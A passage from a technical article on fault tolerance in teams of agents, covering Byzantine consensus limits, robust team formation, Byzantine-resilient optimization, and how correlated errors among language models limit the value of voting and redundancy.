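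Faster software doesn't reduce the number of machines needed, which follows from the overlap argument. A company that replicates a language-model agent this way might wait only a little longer for each answer, but it pays to run the model four times. Each additional copy of the payroll data also gives an attacker another place to steal it from, and PBFT doesn't prevent a faulty machine from leaking the data it holds.

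Castro and Liskov ran all these tests without faults, and their software couldn't yet replace a primary. The figures therefore measure how much the protection reduced performance in normal operation, but not how well the system would perform under attack.

### Limits on time, messages and certainty

Surviving failures takes a minimum amount of time, which researchers count in rounds. In a round, every member can send messages to all the others and then read what it has received. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, proves that any method guaranteed to survive *f* crashes in a team of at least *f* + 2 needs *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case. In that case, one member crashes each round, partway through sending its messages, so only some of the others hear from it. With *f* + 1 rounds, at least one round has no new crash, and in that round the surviving members can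 bring one another up to date.

Dolev and Strong proved that signatures don't lower this limit for Byzantine faults. In the usual case, when the primary is honest and messages arrive promptly, PBFT needs only three exchanges among its copies, whatever the value of *f*. In a bad case, it may have to go through *f* faulty primaries first. Methods that make random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average. They can still take *f* + 1 rounds or more, but the chance of this falls exponentially as *f* grows.

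There is also a minimum number of messages. Dolev and Reischuk (1982) proved in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* that if members make no random choices, the correct ones must sometimes send at least (1 + *f*/2)² messages, even if messages are signed. That is 36 messages for *f* = 10 and 121 for *f* = 20. When *f* is large, doubling it nearly quadruples the minimum.

A team that sends too few messages leaves some member hearing from very few others. If a member hears from at most *f*/2 others, an attacker able to control *f* members can take over all of them and stop them from writing to it. The isolated member then can't know what the rest decided. The attacker only has to suppress messages, not lie, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)*, showed that communication need not grow faster than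 the square of the team's size, even when message delays are unreliable for a time.

Random choices can get around this limit too. Algorand, for example, uses small committees chosen at random, so most members don't have to write to most others. This works only if an attacker who captures a member can't erase messages that member has already sent. If the attacker can erase them, even randomised methods need a number of messages that grows with the square of *f*.

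A team cannot always guarantee liveness, which means eventually producing a result. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied members that have no clocks and a network that delivers every message eventually but may take any length of time. They proved that under these conditions, no method without random choices can guarantee a decision if even one member may crash. This holds even when all members are honest and are choosing between only two options.

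Their proof starts from a situation in which either option could still win. They show that the network can always deliver the next overdue message and leave both options open, if necessary by delaying it until some other messages have arrived. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides. The problem arises because members can't tell whether a silent member has crashed or is about to send the message that would decide the outcome.

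Teams can still reach decisions in practice despite this result. Fischer and colleagues suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing, or asking only that the team decide with probability 1. PBFT makes an assumption about timing. Its copies never carry out conflicting requests, however late messages arrive, but to be sure of finishing, it relies on delays not growing faster than its timers forever. It doubles the timer each time a new primary fails to make progress. A payroll team built this way might pay late during a network failure, but it wouldn't pay two conflicting amounts.

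### Needing fewer members

Signatures solve the problem of the three generals. If the commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants can compare the signed orders, see that he is a traitor, and follow the agreed default. A traitorous lieutenant can't invent an order, because he can't forge the commander's signature. With signatures and dependable timing, Lamport and colleagues found a method that works for any number of traitors. A team that has to convince an outsider by majority vote still needs 2*f* + 1 members, because the outsider must see more correct answers than wrong ones.

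Signatures lower the minimum only when message timing is dependable. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks in which the maximum message delay is unknown or applies only after some unknown moment. In both cases, surviving *f* dishonest members takes at least 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures. A signature proves who sent a message but can't show whether a silent member is slow or faulty. This is why PBFT needs four machines for *f* = 1 despite its cryptography.

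Trusted hardware can lower the number to 2*f* + 1 on such networks. Each member has a small tamper-resistant component that numbers and certifies its outgoing messages and never uses a number twice. A hijacked member can still send nonsense or nothing, but it can't send one message number 12 to the programmer and a different message number 12 to the tester. Any two groups of *f* + 1 members out of 2*f* + 1 share at least one member. Even if that member is faulty, it can't give the two groups conflicting versions without leaving a gap or a contradiction in its numbering. The argument fails if an attacker can make the component certify two messages with the same number.

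A designer can also separate agreeing on the order of requests from carrying them out. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, observed that only agreeing on the order needs 3*f* + 1 members. Once the order is settled, 2*f* + 1 members can carry out the requests, and most of their answers will be correct. For *f* = 1, a company could use four small programs to put the requests in order and three language-model agents, instead of four, to process them. In general, this saves *f* expensive agents.

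Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, went further and ran only *f* + 1 working copies in normal conditions. If *f* + 1 answers match, at least one comes from an honest copy, so the answer is right. If they don't match, the system starts more copies to find the right one. For *f* = 1 the company would usually run two agents. The saving depends on failures being rare, and a single hostile agent can disagree to force the system to start the extra copies. Harp, an earlier file system that Liskov also describes, made a similar saving for crashes. It had *f* + 1 active copies and *f* "witnesses", which stored no files and could usually do other work.

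The table compares the main arrangements. Message counts are for one decision without failures and exclude messages to and from the client, but the rows for signed and unsigned orders give the maximum number. The row for signed orders uses Dolev and Reischuk's method for choosing between two options. The method takes *f* + 2 rounds, and its messages can be long because they may carry many signatures.

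| What the team faces | Members for *f* = 1, 2, 3 | Messages for *f* = 1, 2, 3 | Messages grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crashes, spares kept up to date | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | *f* |
| Wrong answers, trusted voter | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | *f* |
| Crashes only, unreliable network | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 8, 12 | *f* |
| Lies, signed orders, dependable timing | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 12, 24 | *f*² |
| Lies, unreliable network (PBFT) | 4, 7, 10 | 24, 84, 180 | *f*² |
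| Lies, unsigned orders, dependable timing | 4, 7, 10 | 9, 156, 3,609 | faster than exponentially |

Adding members can make a team less reliable if there are too few of them to let it survive another failure. A PBFT team of five or six, like a team of four, survives only one faulty member, and Castro and Liskov note that the extra members just slow it down. The extra members can also fail. If each member independently fails in 1% of tasks, two or more fail together in about 0.06% of tasks in a team of four and 0.15% in a team of six. A team of seven can survive two failures, and three or more members fail together in about 0.003% of tasks. These percentages would be far too low if the members shared a weakness that made them fail together.

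## What it costs to have more than one member able to do each job

Adding members protects a job only if the new members can do it. Three identical payroll agents can cover for one another, but in the customer service team of specialists, a second troubleshooter can't take over when the sorting agent stops. A team can also lose facts that only one member knows. If only one warehouse robot has seen that an aisle is blocked, and it freezes before telling the others, the team loses that knowledge. The remedy is to give a second member the same skill or fact, which usually costs money, reduces the benefit of specialising, or both.

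### Counting who can do what

Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015) treated this as a hiring problem in *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*. Each available agent has a price and a list of tasks it can do, and the designer wants the cheapest team that can still do every task after any *f* members leave. They proved that a team meets this requirement exactly when each task has at least *f* + 1 members who can do it, so the rule for surviving crashes applies to each task separately.

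To check that a team of 30 can lose any three members and still do every task, a designer only has to count how many members can do each task, rather than test all 4,060 possible losses. Okimoto and colleagues call robustness in some sense "for free" because finding the cheapest robust team belongs to the same class of hard problems as finding the cheapest ordinary one. They mean only the computing effort, but the robust team itself can cost far more.

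Suppose a job needs three skills, and a specialist in any one of them costs 3. Three specialists cost 9, but the job stops if any of them does. To survive the loss of any one agent, the team needs two specialists for each skill, so six in total, which cost 18. If the designer can also hire agents with two of the skills for 5 each, three of these, one for each pair of skills, provide two holders of every skill for 15. This is cheaper than six specialists because a two-skill agent costs less than two specialists. Two-skill agents also reduce the cost of a team with no backup from 9 to 8, since one of them and one specialist cover all three skills. At these prices, surviving one loss therefore costs an extra 7.

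Preparing for each further loss tends to cost more than preparing for the one before, because the designer hires the cheapest capable agents first. In an example from Okimoto and colleagues, three of the six available agents can do a certain task, at prices of 2, 3 and 5. Covering the task costs 2 if the team need not survive any losses, 5 if it must survive one and 10 if it must survive two. The team can't survive three losses on any budget, because no fourth agent can do the task. Two agents can do another task in the example, at prices of 1 and 9, so preparing for one loss raises the cost from 1 to 10. The second agent is expensive because it can also do three other tasks, and the designer has to pay for those abilities even if the team doesn't need them.

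All these totals assume that a failed member simply stops. If failed members may give wrong answers instead, each skill needs 2*f* + 1 holders so that the correct ones can outvote them, and the team of three specialists grows to nine.

### What generalists give up

The hiring problem also ignores how well each agent works. A language-model agent with two jobs has more instructions and tools to keep track of, so it may do each job slightly worse than a specialist. Suppose a specialist gets its step right 98% of the time and a two-skill agent 96%, and a case succeeds only if all three steps are right. The table shows the percentage of cases that succeed.

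| Team | Cost | Every member works | One member stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 9 | 94.1 | 0 |
| Six specialists | 18 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Three two-skill agents, equally good at both jobs | 15 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Three two-skill agents, each with a main job and a weaker backup job | 15 | 94.1 | 86.4 |

Compared with three specialists, the two-skill agents in the third row lose 5.6 points of ordinary performance and gain 88.5 when a member stops. Ignoring the cost of the agents, the trade is worthwhile if a member stops in more than about 6% of cases. Six specialists avoid the loss in ordinary performance but cost 3 more than the two-skill agents. The choice between them depends on whether 5.6 points on every case are worth the extra cost.

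In the last row, each agent still does its main job correctly 98% of the time, and its backup job 90% of the time. Ordinary performance doesn't fall, because no agent does its backup job until another agent stops working. A team can achieve this only if learning the second job doesn't make an agent worse at the first. People can often learn a second job without getting worse at their main one, provided they keep practising the main one. For a language-model agent, the designer might keep the backup instructions out of its working text until they are needed.

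The table leaves out speed. When one of three two-skill agents stops, the other two have to share three jobs, so cases will probably take longer. If one of six specialists stops, each job still has at least one agent working only on that job.

### Protecting only the skills that matter most

Schwind, Demirović and colleagues (2023) warn in *Algorithms for partially robust team formation* that full robustness can be prohibitively expensive, and suggest accepting that some skills may be lost when members are absent. Their example is an exhibition where 50% of visitors speak Chinese, 40% Japanese and 10% French. The organisers have a budget of 900 for guides. Two guides can cover all three languages for 330, but if both fall ill, nobody has a guide. A team of five that covers every language after any two absences costs 970, which is over budget. Three guides who speak both Chinese and Japanese,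 plus one who speaks French, cost 690. If any two of the four are absent, at least 90% of visitors still have a guide who speaks their language.

This last team costs 360 more than the cheapest one, and the extra money protects 90% of visitors, at 4 per percentage point. Protecting the remaining 10% would cost another 280, or 28 per point. French is expensive to protect because its speakers charge more and few visitors need them. But a rare skill can still be important. If the French visitors included the exhibition's main sponsor, the designer should give French a higher weight.

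The organisers could also wait and hire replacements after a loss. *Recoverable Team Formation* (Demirović, Schwind and colleagues, 2018) studies this approach. Three guides with one language each cost 350, and replacing any two of them costs at most 230 more, so the total is at most 580, compared with 970 for the larger team. The larger team's main advantage is that it avoids a gap in service. Replacements arrive only for the afternoon, so up to 90% of visitors could spend the morning without a guide who speaks their language.

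Teams of software agents can often replace a lost member faster, since a new copy of a language-model agent may need only the right instructions and tools. This makes repair an attractive way to restore lost skills, but it doesn't recover what the lost agent learned during the task unless that agent had written it down where others could read it.

### When each member knows part of the answer

Members' information can overlap partly, whereas a member usually either has a skill or lacks it. Suppose several sensors are locating a forklift on a warehouse floor, each from a different angle. Each measures the forklift's direction but not its distance, so it reports a line on the floor plan that should pass through the forklift. Two sensors are enough if both lines are correct, because the lines cross at the forklift. If one of three sensors reports a false line, the lines can cross in three places,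 two at a time, and nobody can tell which crossing is right. If one of four sensors reports a false line, the three correct lines still meet at the forklift, and no other point has more than two lines through it.

In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) worked out when this is possible in general. Each member has a cost function, which gives a cost for every possible decision. For a sensor, the cost of a guessed position could be its squared distance from the sensor's line. The team wants the decision with the lowest total cost, but liars can report any costs they like, so the realistic aim is the lowest total for the honest members.

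They proved that, for smooth, bowl-shaped cost functions, a team of *n* can find this decision exactly despite *f* liars if and only if the members have a property called 2*f*-redundancy. This means that any *n* − 2*f* honest members would arrive at the same best decisions as all the honest members together. Up to *f* members may be lying, so the team can count on only *n* − *f* reports that fit together. But a group of that size may include *f* lies chosen to fit, which leaves only *n* − 2*f* honest reports to determine the decision.

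The forklift example also shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose two of the four sensors stand in line with the forklift, so that both report the same line. The third honest sensor's line crosses it at the forklift, and the liar's line crosses it somewhere else. Three sensors' lines now pass through each crossing. The reports would be the same if the forklift were at the other crossing and the third sensor were the liar, so no method can be right in both cases. The team still has four members, but the two in line with the forklift can no longer locate it without help.

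If any *m* honest members can work out the answer, a team that reports to a trusted computer needs *m* + 2*f* members to survive *f* liars. The forklift team needs two sensors if none of them fail, three to survive one crash and four to survive one liar. When every member can find the answer alone, *m* is 1 and the team needs 2*f* + 1 members, as in majority voting. If there is no trusted computer, Gupta and Vaidya also require the team to have more than 3*f* members.

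The condition is stricter than it may look, because it implies that the best decision for the honest members as a group is also the best for each of them individually. Otherwise, swapping one member for another would sometimes change the best decision for a group of *n* − 2*f*. Sensors looking at the same forklift can satisfy the condition because they are all trying to locate it. Robots choosing a meeting place can't if they start from different points and each wants a short trip, because one robot's preferences can't be used to work out where another really is.

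For such cases, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee, provided that costs are never negative and liars are a minority. The team can find a decision whose total cost to all but at most *f* of the honest members is no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest members. The method compares every group of *n* − *f* members and picks the one with the lowest total cost. An honest robot far from the others may therefore have to make a very long trip, because its position looks much like a lie.

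### The error that remains

Real sensors are noisy, so even honest lines won't all cross at a single point. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) measured how far a team falls short of exact redundancy. Their measure, *ε*, is the farthest the best decision can move when up to *f* members are left out of any group of *n* − *f*. No method without random choices can guarantee an error below *ε*, and one method guarantees an error of at most 2*ε*.

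The lower limit comes from an argument like the one about the forklift. If leaving out some honest members moves the best decision by *ε*, liars can invent reports that support a decision the same distance in the opposite direction. The team then has two believable answers 2*ε* apart, and even their midpoint is *ε* from each.

The method with the 2*ε* guarantee looks for the group of *n* − *f* reports whose best decision changes least when *f* of them are removed. With six members and one liar, this takes 30 comparisons. With 30 members and five liars, it takes more than 7.5 billion, so Liu and colleagues also tested faster methods that improve an estimate step by step. At each step, every member proposes a correction. One version discards the largest corrections as suspicious, and the other discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate.

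In a simulation with six members and one liar, *ε* was 0.089. When the liar reversed its corrections, the two versions ended 0.024 and 0.017 from the honest answer. When it sent large random corrections, the errors were below 0.002. Noise had already moved the honest answer about 0.08 from the true value, so the liar did less damage than the noise. Both attacks were simple, though, and a better-planned one might do more harm.

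A designer can shrink *ε* by giving members more of the same information, but the team then holds less information in total. Suppose six agents can each store 1,000 records. With no overlap, they hold 6,000 different records. If every record must survive one crash, each needs two holders, and the team can hold only 3,000. If the team must outvote one liar about any record, each needs three holders, and the team can hold only 2,000. The same problem arises when agents train a shared model. Liu and colleagues point out that 2*f*-redundancy holds when all the members' data come from the same distribution, but this is rarely true in practice. Designers often use several members because each has access to different data.

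Teams without a central computer may need extra members too. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) describes a method in which each member ignores the *f* estimates farthest from its own. The method is quick to compute and finds the exact answer under 2*f*-redundancy, but the proof requires *f*/(*n* − *f*) to be below about 0.17 even in the best case, so a team needs at least seven members for one liar and 14 for two. Slower methods could work with as few as four and seven if the members' information overlaps enough.

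### Extra routes between members

Those results assume that every member can contact every other. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) shows that when some can't, the team needs both overlapping information and a network that meets a certain condition. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) designed networks for a related problem, in which agents learn together while an attacker alters their messages.

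Each agent in their system sees only its own reward, so the agents exchange estimates to work out how well the whole team is doing. Many earlier defences discard extreme values and average the rest. Some altered values still get through, and the agents end up only near what they would have learned without an attack. Lee and Panagou have the agents compare copies instead:

1. Each agent sends its estimates to its neighbours.
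2. Each neighbour passes on everything it received to its own neighbours.
3. An agent may now have several copies of a colleague's estimates, one from each route. It uses them only if enough copies match.

Here *F* is the number of messages the attacker can alter or block across the whole network at each step. If two agents have 2*F* + 1 separate routes of at most two links between them, and one sends a message along every route, at least *F* + 1 true copies arrive. The attacker can produce at most *F* matching false copies, so the receiving agent is safe if it requires matching copies from a majority of the routes, which is *F* + 1.

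In the networks that Lee and Panagou tested, at least 2*F* + 1 routes connected every pair of agents. Their theory also allows pairs with so few routes that neither agent ever accepts the other's estimates. It rules out pairs in between, because an attacker could make one agent accept the other's estimates but not the reverse, which would bias the team's average. They proved that in networks that meet this condition, the agents' estimates of the team's reward settle on the same values as they would without an attack. The proof covers estimates built from simple weighted sums.

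They tested the method with neural networks on ten simulated robots that had to form a circle around a landmark. The attacker altered messages on one or two links of a single robot. In both cases, the team earned about the same reward as a team not under attack, while teams using two earlier defences settled at visibly lower rewards.

Lee and Panagou provide enough routes by choosing 2*F* + 1 agents as hubs and linking each hub to every other agent. A connected network of ten agents needs at least nine links and can have at most 45. This design uses 24 when *F* = 1 and 35 when *F* = 2. The number of messages grows faster than the number of links because, in a second round, agents pass on what they received. Sending one set of estimates each way over nine links takes 18 transmissions per step. With the hubs and the second round, the total rises to 354 when *F* = 1 and 600 when *F* = 2.

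 Some of this extra traffic would be useful anyway, since news spreads faster through a dense network.

The other agents also come to depend on the hubs. With *F* = 1 there are three hubs, and if one stops, many pairs of agents have only two routes left, so the guarantee against an altered message no longer holds for those pairs.

The method also assumes that the agents are honest. Extra routes let a robot confirm what another robot sent, but not whether it was true. If a hijacked robot reports a false reward, its neighbours will pass on the same false figure by every route. Detecting the false report would require another member that can observe the same reward, just as locating the forklift despite a dishonest member required sensors with overlapping views.

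## Checking whether the copies fail together

Three payroll agents can outvote a wrong answer only if two of them are right. If all three misread the same tax rule, they will agree on the wrong answer. This is a common-cause failure, in which several copies fail at once because they share a weakness. Such a failure could affect all four members of a team built to survive only one faulty member.

Suppose each agent is wrong in 10% of tasks. If their errors are independent, at least two out of three are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of tasks. Suppose instead that a shared cause makes all the agents wrong in the same 4% of tasks. If each agent also errs independently in 6.25% of the remaining tasks, its total error rate is still 10%. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

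| Agents voting | Independent errors | Shared cause in 4% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Even with the shared cause, a vote among three agents roughly halves the error rate. But adding two more agents lowers the rate by less than one percentage point, and no number of copies gets it below 4%.

### The effective number of votes

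Let *ρ* be the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same tasks. The effective number of votes in a team of *n* is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five members with *ρ* = 0.5 are worth about 1.7 (5/3) independent votes. As the team grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation even a hundred members are worth less than two independent votes.

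The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance by *n*, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by the effective number. The formula assumes that members are equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated, although people often use the average correlation when the correlations differ. It doesn't give the chance that the majority is wrong.

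Two teams of three can have the same *ρ* but different majority error rates. Suppose that in both teams each member is wrong in 10% of tasks and each pair is wrong together in 4%, so *ρ* is 0.33 and the formula gives 1.8 votes. In the first team, whenever two members are wrong, the third is wrong too, so the majority errs in 4% of tasks. In the second, all three are never wrong together, so each pair's shared errors fall on different tasks. The majority then errs in 12% of tasks, which is worse than a single member.

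Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more members, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them are wrong together. That rate limits every method that picks one of the members' answers. In the first team, no such method can be right on more than 96% of tasks. In the second, at least one member is right on every task, but a vote is still right only 88% of the time. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning, but designers have to count joint failures directly to know how often the vote will fail.

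### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers once hoped that separate authorship would prevent shared mistakes in software. In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write a program to the same specification, and a voter selects the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

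The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. The shared faults the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university didn't cause them.

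The result angered supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent it, and several of his former students blamed casual programming and inadequate testing. They cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that this study had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. A group led by NASA had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, after testing 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own.

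That is a strong answer on independence, but it leaves open how much a more disciplined process would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson never concluded that voting was useless. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of three-program votes at about 40 per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for votes would have been about one per million.

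### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. One part was deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already described this effect mathematically in 1985. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Two programs written separately then fail together with probability

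average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose agents are never wrong on 80% of tasks and have an even chance of being wrong on the other 20%. Each agent is then wrong on 10% of all tasks. A majority is also wrong on half of the hard tasks, so voting leaves the error rate at 10%, whether there are three agents or 33. If the agents were wrong more than half the time on the hard tasks, voting would make the team less accurate than a single agent.

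Programs that AI coding agents write from the same specification can fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can enclose them if they form a long, flat triangle. Programs from several agent systems, in all three languages, made this mistake.

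Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The worst trio still failed 419 times, because voting couldn't correct the result when at least two of its programs failed on the same input.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Suppose a team of three decides by majority vote, and two members are wrong. If those two match 60% of the time, they outvote the correct member 60% of the time.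 In the other 40% of cases, all three answers differ and the team has no majority.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so wrong answers will match more often than random choice would predict. But a tempting option can still mislead the whole team. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting gave no way to identify which one.

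Sharing a developer or a base model makes models' errors somewhat more alike. On the leaderboard with the 42% average, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, other things equal, and that a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On the other leaderboard, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

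*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

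Question difficulty may explain much of this similarity. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method counted shared blind spots as difficult questions, so they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared when they added other companies' models.

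When three agents all get a payroll wrong, the cause may be a hard case or the training they share. The cause makes no difference when predicting how often a vote fails, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Another company's model may correct a blind spot that comes from one company's training, but it probably won't help with a case that every model finds hard.

Using several suppliers has so far given limited protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation a panel of any size is limited to 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. The correct label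 was the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, when all nine models gave the same answer in the first test, it was wrong 9% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) sensibly recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept a false claim with probability

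*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, this would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family were wrong 15% of the time, shared errors would be 4.3%, which removes the benefit. In the test itself, which read judgements from the models' internal activity, shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

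### Why better models add less redundancy than expected

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) examined whether a more accurate model makes joint failures rarer in teams whose members have to infer what their teammates know or want. They first calculated how accurate a member must be for acting on its inferences to do more good than harm. If a correct action gains one point and a wrong one loses *L*, the break-even accuracy is *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% when *L* = 1, 80% when *L* = 4 and 90% when *L* = 9.

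Simulations showed the same pattern. In one, a coordinator assigned tasks to 12 workers without knowing which rules they followed. The break-even accuracy rose from 65.5% when a bad assignment only wasted a turn to 77.9% when it also removed the worker for several turns. It stayed the same for mistakes that could never lead to a worker's removal. An agent's accuracy in one job is therefore not enough to establish that it is good enough for another, where mistakes may have worse consequences.

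Beaumaster and Schrater studied redundancy with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. In their version, each of the four players secretly follows one of two conventions about what hints mean, and the other three try to work out which. Any of the three who gets it right can give a hint that saves an important card, so this protection fails only if all three are wrong.

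They gave language models the opening rounds of 250 games and asked for each player's convention. Among players who had received a hint, and so had given the models some evidence to work with, the results were:

| Model | One copy wrong | Three copies wrong | Three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The better model cut individual errors by about two-thirds but joint errors by less than half. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong as often as 1.64 independent observers of the same accuracy would be. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 1.11, so the second and third copies added very little protection. (This measure considers only the case in which everyone is wrong, so it differs from the effective number of votes.)

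An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every copy is certain to misread 5% of players and, independently of the other copies, has an even chance of misreading each player in another 20%. Each copy is wrong about 15% of players, and three copies are all wrong about 7.5%. If a better model removes all the uncertain cases, individual and joint errors both fall to 5%, because every copy still misreads the same players. Giving Opus 5.5 more time to reason increased its tokens per answer 13-fold but made it no more accurate on these players, and three copies were still worth only 1.10 observers.

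Shared errors also raise the accuracy the team needs to break even. In Hanabi with five lives, that accuracy was 62% when observers erred independently and 73% when they all had the same reading of each player.

Shared errors help, however, when a task fails if *any* member is wrong. If two members are each wrong 20% of the time, such a task fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 20% of the time when they always err together. A task that fails only if both are wrong fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with shared ones. A designer therefore wants independent errors among copies that back each other up, but may prefer shared errors among agents that each do a different necessary step.

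### Estimating shared error on one's own tasks

Benchmarks can't tell a company how often its own payroll agents will be wrong together, but the company can measure it:

1. Collect past tasks with known answers, drawn at random from the work the team will do. Keep a separate set of difficult cases, so that they don't distort the overall rate.
2. Run every candidate member on every task, with the instructions and sources it will use in practice. Don't let members see one another's answers.
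3. Count how often the vote would give a wrong answer, how often it would give none and how often every member is wrong. Compare the vote with the best single member as well as with the average one.
4. Work out how uncertain these rates are. If the members are never all wrong in 300 tasks, the true rate is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Thirty clean tasks would only show that it is probably below about 10%.
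5. Read the joint failures and look for a shared source, instruction or misconception. Change one thing at a time, then test the new team on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

The test can be cheap, as Chen's main comparison of 67 models cost about $111 in model fees. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%.

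The test should also use the answer format the job requires. When Chen gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions. Multiple choice can hide joint failures because, if enough models guess, one will probably pick the right option.

If the company has no known answers, it can look for shared contradictions, as Gorbett and colleagues suggest. It might ask two agents whether an employee worked more than 40 hours and, separately, whether the employee worked 40 hours or fewer. If both agents answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But if both say yes to the wrong one and no to the right one, the check finds nothing. It therefore gives only a minimum for the shared error rate, and a result of zero doesn't prove that the agents err independently.

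No practical test can establish extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the level required of life-critical software. Knight and Leveson put that level at no more than one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even a single test run of a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years.

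### What diversity costs

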